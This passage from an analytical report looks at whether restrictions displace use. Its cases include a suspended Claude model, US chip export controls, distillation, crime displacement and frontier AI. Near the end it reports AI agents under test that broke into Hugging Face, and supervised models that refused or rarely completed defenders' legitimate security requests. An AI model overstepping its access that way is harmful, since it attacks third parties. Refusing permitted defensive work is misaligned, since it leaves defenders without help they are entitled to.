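The American companies already had only a 33 per cent share in the week before Fable 5 came out. It fell by about 3 points after the order, much less than the 22 points they had lost since January. The Chinese companies' combined share didn't rise in this table. Z.ai gained share, but DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost it.

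The table is weak evidence. Its shares add up to only 95 per cent in the last week, and if the missing 5 per cent is just a calculation error, the Chinese companies' share rose by about 1.5 points after the order. The post counts only eight companies and only the text that users send to the models. It also gives Z.ai a share of zero in early June, although its own daily figures for an older model, GLM-5.1, imply about 2 per cent. Still, these flaws could not hide a sudden move of most Claude users to Chinese models.

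Most of Z.ai's growth must have come from sources other than Anthropic's customers, although the post argues that GLM took them. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 to 17.6 per cent between the second week and the fourth, but its traffic fell only from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens. Even with 20.7 per cent of the growing total, Anthropic would have had only about 1 trillion more tokens in the fourth week, less than half of Z.ai's roughly 2.1 trillion. Anthropic's traffic in the last full week of the suspension was also about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out.

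The release of GLM-5.2 also seems to explain the daily figures better than the order does. Fable 5 went offline on a Friday evening. The following Monday, GLM-5.1 processed 50 billion tokens, fewer than its earlier average of about 63 billion. GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and settled at around 330 billion a day. Some former Fable 5 users may have been waiting for a better model than GLM-5.1, so the order could still have added to GLM-5.2's success. But in Fradkin's data, good new models spread quickly even when no competitor has been banned.

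### Price, spending and what the shares leave out

Chinese models had been gaining mainly for reasons unrelated to export controls. An OpenRouter analyst quoted by Quartz says open Chinese models are 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than the best American ones. JDN also credits a series of strong Chinese releases in the spring. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that American AI companies were moving business customers from flat subscriptions to charges per token, and that Amazon, Walmart, Uber and others had capped their employees' use of AI or pushed them towards cheaper models.

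American models' share of OpenRouter traffic can also fall while their use rises. When the share drops from 55 to 33 per cent, use still rises if total traffic grows by more than two-thirds. By JDN's count, the platform's monthly traffic grew about eighteenfold in the 11 months from September 2025. Many of the tokens that Chinese models processed in June were probably for work that nobody had been doing with AI in January, rather than work taken from American models.

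Token shares also exaggerate how much money moved. If American models process 33 per cent of tokens and cost five times as much per token as the Chinese models that process the rest, they receive about 71 per cent of the spending.

Company spending data suggest a smaller shift than OpenRouter's data do. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from Ramp, which handles business spending. Among Ramp customers that paid for AI, the share paying for platforms that run open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July. That period includes the five months before the suspension, and the data do not count open models that companies run on their own computers.

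Chinese models still led on OpenRouter long after Fable 5 returned. The week ending 22 November was their 30th in a row with more traffic than all other models combined, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). So the run began in the week ending 3 May, about when DeepSeek released its V4 model and almost six weeks before the order.

The suspension may still have had a slower effect that these records can't isolate. Two start-up executives told Dawn that the suspension had made relying on a single company look risky. A customer who adds a second supplier as a backup may send it almost no traffic at first, so the change would barely show in usage shares. OpenRouter lets developers choose a fallback model that is used automatically when the first is unavailable. If more customers chose a rival company's model as their fallback after June 2026,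 a later suspension could send far more work to competitors than this one did.

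## Restrictions on chips and on the supply of rival AI models

The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 took a finished model away from its users. A government can also restrict what developers need to build a model. The main example is the US control on exports of AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. A Chinese developer that can't buy the best chips can use weaker ones, rent computing power abroad or train with less of it. The effect depends on how much of the lost computing power developers replace and how far the remaining shortage delays their models.

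### Chips made to fit under the limit

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992.

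Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded by slowing only the connection between chips. Its A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and the newer H100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second but processed it as fast as the originals.

| Chip | Legal to export to China | Processing score | Connection (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
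| A100 | Not without a licence since October 2022 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | Until October 2023 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | Not without a licence since October 2022 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | Until April 2025, then by licence | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | Case by case since January 2026 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

The restricted seller made the substitute, so buyers didn't have to change suppliers or rewrite their software. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slower connection between chips. The H800's harm ratio for training was probably not far below 1.

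In October 2023 the US government dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. It also added a second tier of controls, starting at a score of 2,400 for most chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368.

The H20 was a much weaker substitute for training, with about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped around a million of them in 2024, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s in raw processing. But the speed at which a finished model answers users depends heavily on how fast the chip reads its memory, and the H20 did this faster than the H100. The H20's harm ratio was therefore about 0.15 for training a model and close to 1 for running one.

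Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, when the American government began to require a licence for them too. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes the shortage that followed. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, admitted that its new Kimi K2 model was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a release to avoid similar trouble. The American government allowed H20 sales again in July. Chinese companies had still managed to train models, but they apparently had no good replacement for the H20 to run them on at such short notice.

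The H200 has almost seven times the H20's processing score. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case instead of generally refusing them, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. Exports can't exceed half the processing power that goes to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment.

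The Chinese government, however, told AI companies there to hold off buying the H200, to protect China's own chip industry. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips*, which gives few sources for its figures, says the companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are made mainly for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. The American rules alone were not enough to predict this, because the companies' own government had discouraged them from buying the closest legal substitute.

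### Renting the chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use banned chips without importing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for advanced chips then fell in China and rose in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

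According to 80,000 Hours, renting is the biggest source of American computing power for Chinese developers. In one case it describes, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, because sending the data online could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers. If each server had eight chips, which is common, they had about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3. A rented chip is as useful for training as an identical one in Beijing, so its harm ratio is 1.

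The US government closed this route in stages. In May, BIS (2026) stressed in guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences to obtain advanced chips. In November, it issued a rule specifically on renting, which it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls.

Since 19 November, a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence to give a Chinese-headquartered company access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sites sharing a workload count as one, and that the rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content. Operators that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

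The limit equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's figures imply that a cluster of that size would take about five months to train V3 instead of two. The newest Chinese models are several times larger, so renting just under the limit is a poor substitute for a larger cluster when training them. But a company could still rent chips at several unconnected sites to run a finished model.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, describes the first reactions. Moonshot had reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It was looking for computing power in Europe, where the same limit applies, and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, but a person who knew its operations said capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions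 are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asia, which would be consistent with a sudden loss of Chinese customers.

### Chinese chips and cheaper training

The main Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend series. Measured by processing score, the forthcoming Ascend 950DT is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100 or H200 and more than three times as powerful as its H20. The 950DT has about 4 per cent of the top processing speed of Nvidia's Rubin, according to figures in Tom's Hardware, but that isn't the right comparison for a company that can't legally obtain Rubin.

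The larger problem is the number of chips. An American export-control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though some industry estimates were several times higher. The controls also prevent China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, the fast memory that AI chips use, both of which Huawei needs for production. 80,000 Hours says that only 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory, and that the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower parts.

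By its estimate, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will provide two-thirds of China's total by the end of 2027, five years after the first ban. Domestic substitutes would provide at most the remaining third. Without the American chips, the United States would have about 48 times as much computing power as China.

Smugglers supplied some chips as well, with about $1 billion worth entering China in roughly three months of 2025, according to Mint.

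Chinese developers also learned to train with less computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in late 2025 on a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scored slightly higher, at 147. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computing power to train, though it calls that figure speculative.

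The controls can't fully explain this efficiency, because American developers were training efficient models too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, used about the same amount of computing power and scored 140.

### Distillation

Some of the apparent efficiency may come from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer of the weaker model needs less computing power because someone else has already trained the stronger one.

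Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. OpenAI has similarly accused people associated with Moonshot. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that American security agencies also accused Chinese developers in September. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits design changes. The American companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved.

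80,000 Hours reports an estimate that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind if computing power were the only factor, but they are actually about six and a half months behind. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half of the gap, the same effect as having four times as many chips.

These figures fit a rule in which each doubling of the computing gap adds the same delay. A sixteenfold gap is four doublings, so each adds 3.25 months, and quadrupling China's chips would remove 6.5 months. By this rule, Chinese developers would have to lose about 40 per cent of their computing power for the lag to grow from 6.5 to 9 months. Better training methods could also explain part of the 6.5 months credited to distillation. If so, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag by less than 6.5 months.

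Restrictions on distillation have already shifted demand to other models. As Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to a source in the Business Times report. If those models are nearly as good to learn from, defences at two companies will achieve little. But the same source said the defences had slowed Moonshot down, so the substitutes don't seem to have been perfect.

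### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models released up to December 2025 trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Its figures for open-weight models are lower. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put their average lag behind the best models at three months, and a later one gives four months for the period since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI also estimates that the best score rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would be almost seven months. The difference between four and seven months suggests that such lags can't be measured very precisely.

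In July 2026 China seemed to be catching up with the United States. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose and published itself (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). By September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth on the index because American companies had released better models.

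| Comparison | Estimated lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 |
| Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| Open-weight models and the frontier, September 2026 (Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware) | 3 to 6 |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware) | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese and Western models if distillation becomes harder (Tom's Hardware) | up to 9 |

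The nine-month figure is a projection, and Tom's Hardware doesn't explain how it was calculated. The site also reports that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model 47. That gap isn't directly comparable with the one in July, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that slightly lowered the Chinese scores.

Evidence of delays is stronger than evidence of a nine-month lag. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and missed the date. A source told Reuters that defences against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new rental rule could push the release into 2027. The rule had been in force for only a week and gave existing suppliers until February, so it is very unlikely to have caused the initial delay. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months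 to 12 or more if it loses all foreign computing power. One person estimated that its next model, Kimi K4, could arrive around the middle of 2027. These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and the companies may have reasons to blame American rules for delays.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the rental rule to mostly delay new flagship models, because pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, takes enormous computing power. He expects defences against distillation to affect smaller updates sooner, because distillation is more useful in post-training, which improves a model's performance at particular tasks.

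### A rival industry or a delay

Critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. DeepSeek and Z.ai are adapting their models to Ascend chips, and Beijing's advice against the H200 gives Huawei more customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips to keep Chinese developers on American technology, which would also benefit Nvidia. But some of Ascend's growth would have happened anyway, since Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019, three years before the controls, and the Chinese government was already paying for domestic chip production.

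Supporters of the controls point to the persistent lag and the shortage of computing power. Qian says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory limit China most, and that the shortage leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to test new ideas. But the size of the lag doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule, and Chinese developers also have less money. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. They might have trailed by several months even without controls.

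Both sides could be right about different periods. Chan expects the gap to widen at first and the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. He thinks the real test will be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Paul Triolo, a consultant also quoted by VOA, calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

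Annual figures for China's computing power, split into domestic, imported and rented chips, would show how much of the computing power lost to the controls each source replaced. If output of Huawei's Ascend chips rises quickly after February 2027 while total computing power barely falls, the controls will have shifted demand to a rival. If total computing power falls and new models arrive later, the controls will have delayed AI development in China.

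The rental rule also allows a difference-in-differences comparison. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. If their models' average lag grew from 6 to 10 months by late 2027, while the lag of developers that rely on computing power inside China grew from 6 to 8, the estimated effect of the rule would be two months. That estimate would be too low if Moonshot and Alibaba switched to Huawei chips and left fewer for the other developers, because the rule would then have delayed the comparison group too.

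## Conditions that make displacement large or small

Criminologists have long studied whether making one crime harder to commit leads offenders to give up, commit another crime or move elsewhere. They can draw on many more evaluations than researchers who study bans on goods, and several teams have pooled them.

### How often crime moves

*Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier, such as better locks or identity checks. The evaluations contained 574 observations on whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of them. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places, at times or among offences that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

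Diffusion can occur because offenders don't know exactly where the extra risk ends. It counts as a negative diversion ratio in the net-harm sum. The EU's ban on wild-bird imports may be an example, since other countries then imported fewer birds too. Bird flu could also explain the drop.

Most of the diffusion that Guerette and Bowers found was geographical. Someone who buys a different product after a ban is more like an offender who picks a different target or type of offence than one who moves to another street. In the breakdown in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's police guide, *The Evidence on Displacement*, displacement appeared in 28 per cent of the 220 observations involving target or offence type, and diffusion in 19 per cent.

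These percentages measure how often evaluations found displacement, so they aren't diversion ratios. An evaluation counts as showing displacement whether one burglary in a hundred moved or nearly all of them did. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved to other places with the amount prevented in only 13 of the studies, and the displaced amount tended to be smaller. The data are also rough, because reviewers recorded whether results were "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer.

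Later reviews of policing mostly agree. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) pools studies of extra policing at the few addresses and street corners where crime is concentrated. Of 40 tests for effects on nearby areas, 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. Only one of the 11, from a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia, was statistically significant, and the patrols there still prevented more violent crime than they displaced. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) pools 20 studies of measures in larger areas and reports no significant displacement or diffusion.

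The largest experiment contradicts this consensus. In 2016 the city of Bogotá let researchers randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets to doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither for eight months. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that crime mostly seemed to move to neighbouring streets. A working-paper version rules out a fall in total crime of more than 2 to 3 per cent. Braga and colleagues object that streets in different groups were next to each other, so patrols on one could have affected another. But Blattman and colleagues designed their analysis to handle such spillovers, and their trial deserves more weight than a typical small study that looks for displaced crime only a block or two away.

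The pooled evidence on drug enforcement provides little information about displacement. *Street-level drug law enforcement* (Mazerolle, Eggins and Higginson, 2020) combined 18 studies, but it doesn't report how much dealing moved elsewhere, and it excluded prescription drugs. It found that drug crime in targeted areas ended up about 22 per cent lower than in comparison areas. Drug crime fell by 30 per cent where operations covered whole neighbourhoods or larger areas, but didn't change significantly where they targeted small places. If dealers had simply moved nearby, recorded drug crime should have fallen most in the small places. Mazerolle and colleagues instead suggest that larger operations did better because police find it easier to recruit partners, such as treatment centres and councils, across a large area.

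### Why full displacement is rare

Many offenders take easy opportunities but won't go to much trouble to replace them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide describes a street prostitution market in London where police closed roads and increased patrols. Many of the women had worked there because it was an easy way to make money, and they left the trade when it became harder. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no increase in a range of other crimes that fraudsters might have turned to.

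The same applies to many purchases. Most Californian shoppers who lost free plastic bags had no second use for them, so they didn't buy bin bags instead. But a person who switches to a legal product doesn't risk arrest and may find it on the same shelf. Displacement to legal goods is therefore probably more common than displacement between crimes, and the 26 per cent figure for crime is a poor starting estimate.

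Researchers can also miss displacement when buyers switch to many different products. Suppose a banned product sold 100 units a week, and half of those sales move evenly to 25 other products that each sell 100. Sales of each substitute rise by only 2 per cent, which is easy to miss among normal weekly changes.

### Which cases researchers study

In research on policing, publication bias probably hides displacement. Hatten and Piza (2022) argue in *When Crime Moves Where Does It Go?* that many evaluations don't report on displacement and that journals favour studies of successful policing. In the review *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, only 8 of the 30 studies that could have tested for displacement or diffusion did so quantitatively. Braga and colleagues found that the average fall in crime at targeted places was more than three times as large in journal articles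 as in theses, reports and other sources.

Research on product bans may have the opposite bias, because a ban that backfires makes a more interesting paper than one that works. Suppose 80 of 100 bans have a diversion ratio of 0.1 and the other 20 have a ratio of 0.8, for an average of 0.24. If researchers study half of the high-ratio bans and a tenth of the low-ratio ones, the published average will be 0.49, about twice the true average.

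This bias is plausible, but there is no good count of unstudied bans to test it against. At least five economics papers have examined what people took after the OxyContin redesign, though a rise in overdose deaths would attract researchers for other reasons too. Findings of little displacement do get published, such as those on the brief methamphetamine shortage in California.

### The main cases compared

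The table gives the best available figure for each of the main cases. "No ratio" means that the data don't allow a meaningful calculation.

| Restricted good | Substitute | Substitute's legal status | Diversion ratio or nearest figure | Duration or period studied | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snickers in vending machines | Peanut M&Ms | Legal | 0.18 | Up to 3 weeks | Fair: experiment without random assignment |
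| Thin plastic bags, California | Bin bags | Legal | 0.12 to 0.22 by number, 0.30 by weight | No sign of fading | Good: bans at different dates |
| Thin plastic bags, Chicago | Thick plastic and paper bags | Legal | No ratio: 82% of customers still used disposable bags, against 90% in suburbs | 17 months | Weak for the ban, good for the later tax |
| Flavoured vapes, United States | Cigarettes | Legal | 0.55 to 0.75 if one pod replaces one pack | Data to March 2023 | Fair: vape shops missing |
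| Menthol cigarettes, Canada | Plain cigarettes | Legal | No ratio: total sales fell 4.6% | Not established | Weak: no comparison group |
| OxyContin | Generic oxycodone | Legal on prescription | 0.68 in high-misuse areas | Data to 2012 | Weak: rough calculation |
| OxyContin | Opana ER | Legal on prescription | 0.41 | 18 months, until its redesign | Fair: national trends, with support from state data |
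| OxyContin | Heroin | Illegal | No ratio: 3.1 extra deaths per 100,000 for each one-point fall in misuse | Several years | Fair: strong on timing, but disputed |
| Hydrocodone combinations | Other opioid painkillers | Legal on prescription | About 0.22 in prescriptions, under 0.1 in tablets | 1 year | Weak: before and after only |
| Methamphetamine, California | Cocaine, heroin | Illegal | No ratio: little sign of switching | 4 to 18 months | Fair: several independent measures |
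| Giant water bug, Japan | Similar water insects | Legal at the time | 0.62 in year one, 0.78 over two years | At least 2 years | Fair: one auction site |
| Tokyo salamander, Japan | Other salamanders | Legal | No ratio: the calculated 3.6 is implausible | Significant in year one only | Weak |
| Wild birds, European Union | Sales to other countries | Mostly legal | About 0 | Data to 2011 | Fair: large fall, several causes |
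| European eel | American eel | Legal | No ratio: Maine's catch rose by about 8 tonnes | Data to 2012 | Weak: Japanese eels also scarce |
| Elephant ivory | Mammoth ivory | Legal | No ratio: at most a tenth of earlier ivory exports by weight | Began over 10 years later | Weak |
| Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, China | A800 and H800 | Legal until October 2023 | No ratio: about 100,000 A800s ordered | About 1 year | Weak: press reports |
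| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Legal | 0.15 to 0.37 of all requests, 0.70 to 0.92 of labelled ones | 19 days | Weak: most requests unlabelled |

An average of these ratios would mean very little because they are based on different units, such as packets, prescriptions and pull requests, and each covers only the substitutes that researchers measured. The 0.18 ratio for Peanut M&Ms, for example, excludes Snickers buyers who switched to Twix.

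### The substitute

Displacement is larger when people can use a substitute in much the same way as the restricted good. In an experiment that removed Snickers from vending machines, Peanut M&Ms and Twix gained about four times as much as their existing sales would have predicted. The evidence is therefore causal, although the exact figures are uncertain.

The closeness of substitutes affects what people switch to if they still want a product, but it doesn't determine how many still want one. Doctors could prescribe several close alternatives to hydrocodone, yet these replaced less than a quarter of the lost prescriptions, probably because many patients didn't need the refills.

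Displacement may also depend on how easily suppliers can provide a substitute. Makers of synthetic cannabinoids could bring out a new compound soon after each ban, while collectors of mammoth ivory depend on what they can find in the Siberian ground. This contrast is suggestive, but the two markets differ in too many other ways for it to be proof. There is better evidence that displacement is larger where a substitute is already available. After the OxyContin redesign, heroin deaths rose most in states that had both high oxycodone use and an established heroin problem. This is a comparison between states, however, and they may have differed in other ways that also affected deaths.

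### The buyer

People with a habit or a strong need are more likely to look for a replacement. After the United Kingdom banned new psychoactive drugs in 2016, many young people stopped using them, but synthetic cannabinoids remained common among prisoners and homeless people. When Bogotá streets were randomly assigned police patrols, property crime moved more readily than violent crime, perhaps because thieves have a lasting reason to steal, while many violent crimes are impulsive. These comparisons don't establish that motive caused the differences, since even in Bogotá only the patrols were randomly assigned.

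California's methamphetamine shortage fits this condition poorly. Many users were presumably dependent, yet few seem to have switched to cocaine or heroin. Possible reasons are that the shortage was brief, that neither drug was a good enough replacement, or that the researchers' data missed some switching. Dependence alone is not enough to predict a large shift.

Displacement is smaller when switching is difficult, and it favours familiar alternatives. Developers who lost Claude Fable 5 could choose Opus 4.8 in the same programming tool, and most of their labelled Claude work went to that model. OpenRouter's records show no sudden move of Claude users to Chinese models, which would have meant changing supplier. This comparison can't separate the ease of switching from the similarity of the two Claude models. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses the term "familiarity decay" for a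 similar pattern in crime, where offenders who move tend to stay close to places they know.

Buyers who want the authentic product should be less likely to switch to a legal substitute and more likely to stay in the illegal market. Traders sell mammoth ivory under its own name, but some lion bone probably reaches customers who think they are buying tiger and might refuse it if they knew. Stigma can have the opposite effect, because people who would be ashamed to buy a banned product may welcome a respectable version of it. Both effects are only plausible, since none of the cases includes measurements of buyers' motives before and after a ban.

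### The restriction

A narrow ban leaves close substitutes on sale. After Chicago banned thin plastic bags, most customers used thick plastic or paper ones. The city's later tax on all disposable bags cut their use substantially. The estimate of the tax's effect is causal, but comparing it with the ban doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because a tax differs from a ban in other ways too.

Broad bans don't always work, because they can still leave users with an illegal substitute. In Poland, recorded poisonings from new drugs fell after the shops closed but later rose far above their earlier level, partly because reporting improved.

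Advance notice of a ban changes when displacement happens. Legal trade in many species surged before international bans took effect, which may have let some buyers delay looking for a substitute, while users of Claude Fable 5 had no chance to stock up. This evidence is only a comparison between different cases.

Longer restrictions plausibly cause more displacement because they give buyers time to form new habits and suppliers of substitutes time to expand, but this effect is harder to establish. Heroin deaths kept rising for years after the permanent OxyContin redesign, while the brief methamphetamine shortage led to little switching. However, the two cases also involved different drugs and users, so duration may not explain the difference.

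### Who makes the switch

Displacement can be close to complete if a shop or manufacturer chooses the substitute. When Chicago banned thin plastic bags, retailers handed out thicker ones at the checkout, so customers didn't have to change their habits. Buyers had even less to decide when manufacturers replaced BPA with similar chemicals. Under California's bag bans, shoppers had to decide whether to buy bin bags, and those purchases replaced less than half of the plastic the bans eliminated. The contrast between Chicago and California comes from two studies that measured different things.

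### How well the conditions predict

These conditions come from the cases they are meant to explain, so their fit with those cases can't confirm them. They also overlap, because a ban that leaves a close substitute on sale usually leaves one that is easy to switch to, and dependent users often have dealers who can supply something else.

Hatten and Piza ran a stricter test of what predicts displacement after a foot patrol operation in Newark, New Jersey. They used theories of crime to choose street features that might attract displaced robberies, then checked them against police records. Streets with bus stops had more robberies displaced from elsewhere. Corner shops, which one might also expect to attract robbers, were associated with less displacement to other times of day. Some other relationships also ran in unexpected directions, even though the study covered a single crime in part of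 one city.

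## Whether the analogy holds for frontier AI

Opponents of restrictions on frontier AI often argue that users will move to models that are harder to supervise. The argument has five steps:

1. A restriction on a frontier model doesn't reduce demand for what the model does.
2. Other models can do much the same work.
3. Users switch to those models.
4. Nobody supervises those models as closely.
5. The restriction therefore fails to reduce the risk, or increases it.

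*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the investor David Sacks, who sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform anyway. Gomes (2026) makes this case at greater length in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that restrictions push people who have no supervised alternative towards unauthorised tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation. He mainly discusses restrictions on open-weight models, but the same reasoning applies when open-weight models are the substitute.

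Gomes does not measure displacement. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That figure counts organisations, so a company where one person breaks the rule counts the same as one where everyone does. Employees who use a prohibited tool have also ignored the restriction instead of switching to a substitute. Gomes claims only that restrictions "may" displace risks, and he expects less displacement where users can turn to a monitored service.

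### How easily ordinary users can switch

For most everyday work, a slightly weaker model is good enough. Developers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 kept up their pace, and most of their labelled Claude work went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also runs Opus 4.8, applies safeguards to it and can ban accounts, so the known part of this shift stayed under the same company's supervision. This contradicts the fourth step of the argument.

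Moving to an open-weight model takes more effort. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains that customers usually buy a complete service, which combines the model with other software, reliable servers and a contract they trust. After DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, use of open-weight models rose sharply, but use of closed ones kept growing.

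Taboga's figures suggest that price isn't what keeps customers with closed models. The last column shows the cost of running the same tests on each model.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens ($) | Tokens per second | Cost of the tests ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 50.00 | 73 | 5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 25.00 | 58 | 3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 30.00 | 69 | 3,443 |
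| Kimi K3 | Open | 15.00 | 33 | 2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 4.40 | 177 | 712 |

A Fable 5 customer who switched to GLM-5.2 could have cut the cost of this work by 87 per cent and received answers more than twice as fast. Yet Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter grew during the suspension, so quality, habit or trust must have mattered more than price to many of its customers.

Share prices also suggest that Chinese models compete mostly with one another. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, Z.ai's shares fell by 35 per cent and MiniMax's by 17 per cent. Futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 2 and 5 per cent. Taboga warns that other news moved markets that week and that the futures may not be reliable.

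Companies that have built a model into their own software face extra work when they switch models. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every internal tool and automated process that used Fable 5, then disable or redirect it. Redirecting to Opus 4.8 might require only a new model name, while switching to another company's model might also require a contract and a security review.

### When supervised models refuse the work

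The expense and effort of switching models matter less if every supervised model refuses a task. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse data from the attack, leading American models refused to help because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead, according to ChinaTechNews' *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026).

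This is a clear case of displacement, but the displaced work was defensive, so it did no obvious harm, though the defender lost time and American companies lost business. Hugging Face works with open models every day, which made the switch easier for it than for most victims of an attack.

Other defenders had the same problem. According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests defenders typically make when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved users, completed 95 per cent. TechRadar couldn't verify these numbers, and OpenAI had a new product to promote. If the figures are roughly right, a defender without approval had to do this work by hand or find another model.

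### What would-be misusers need

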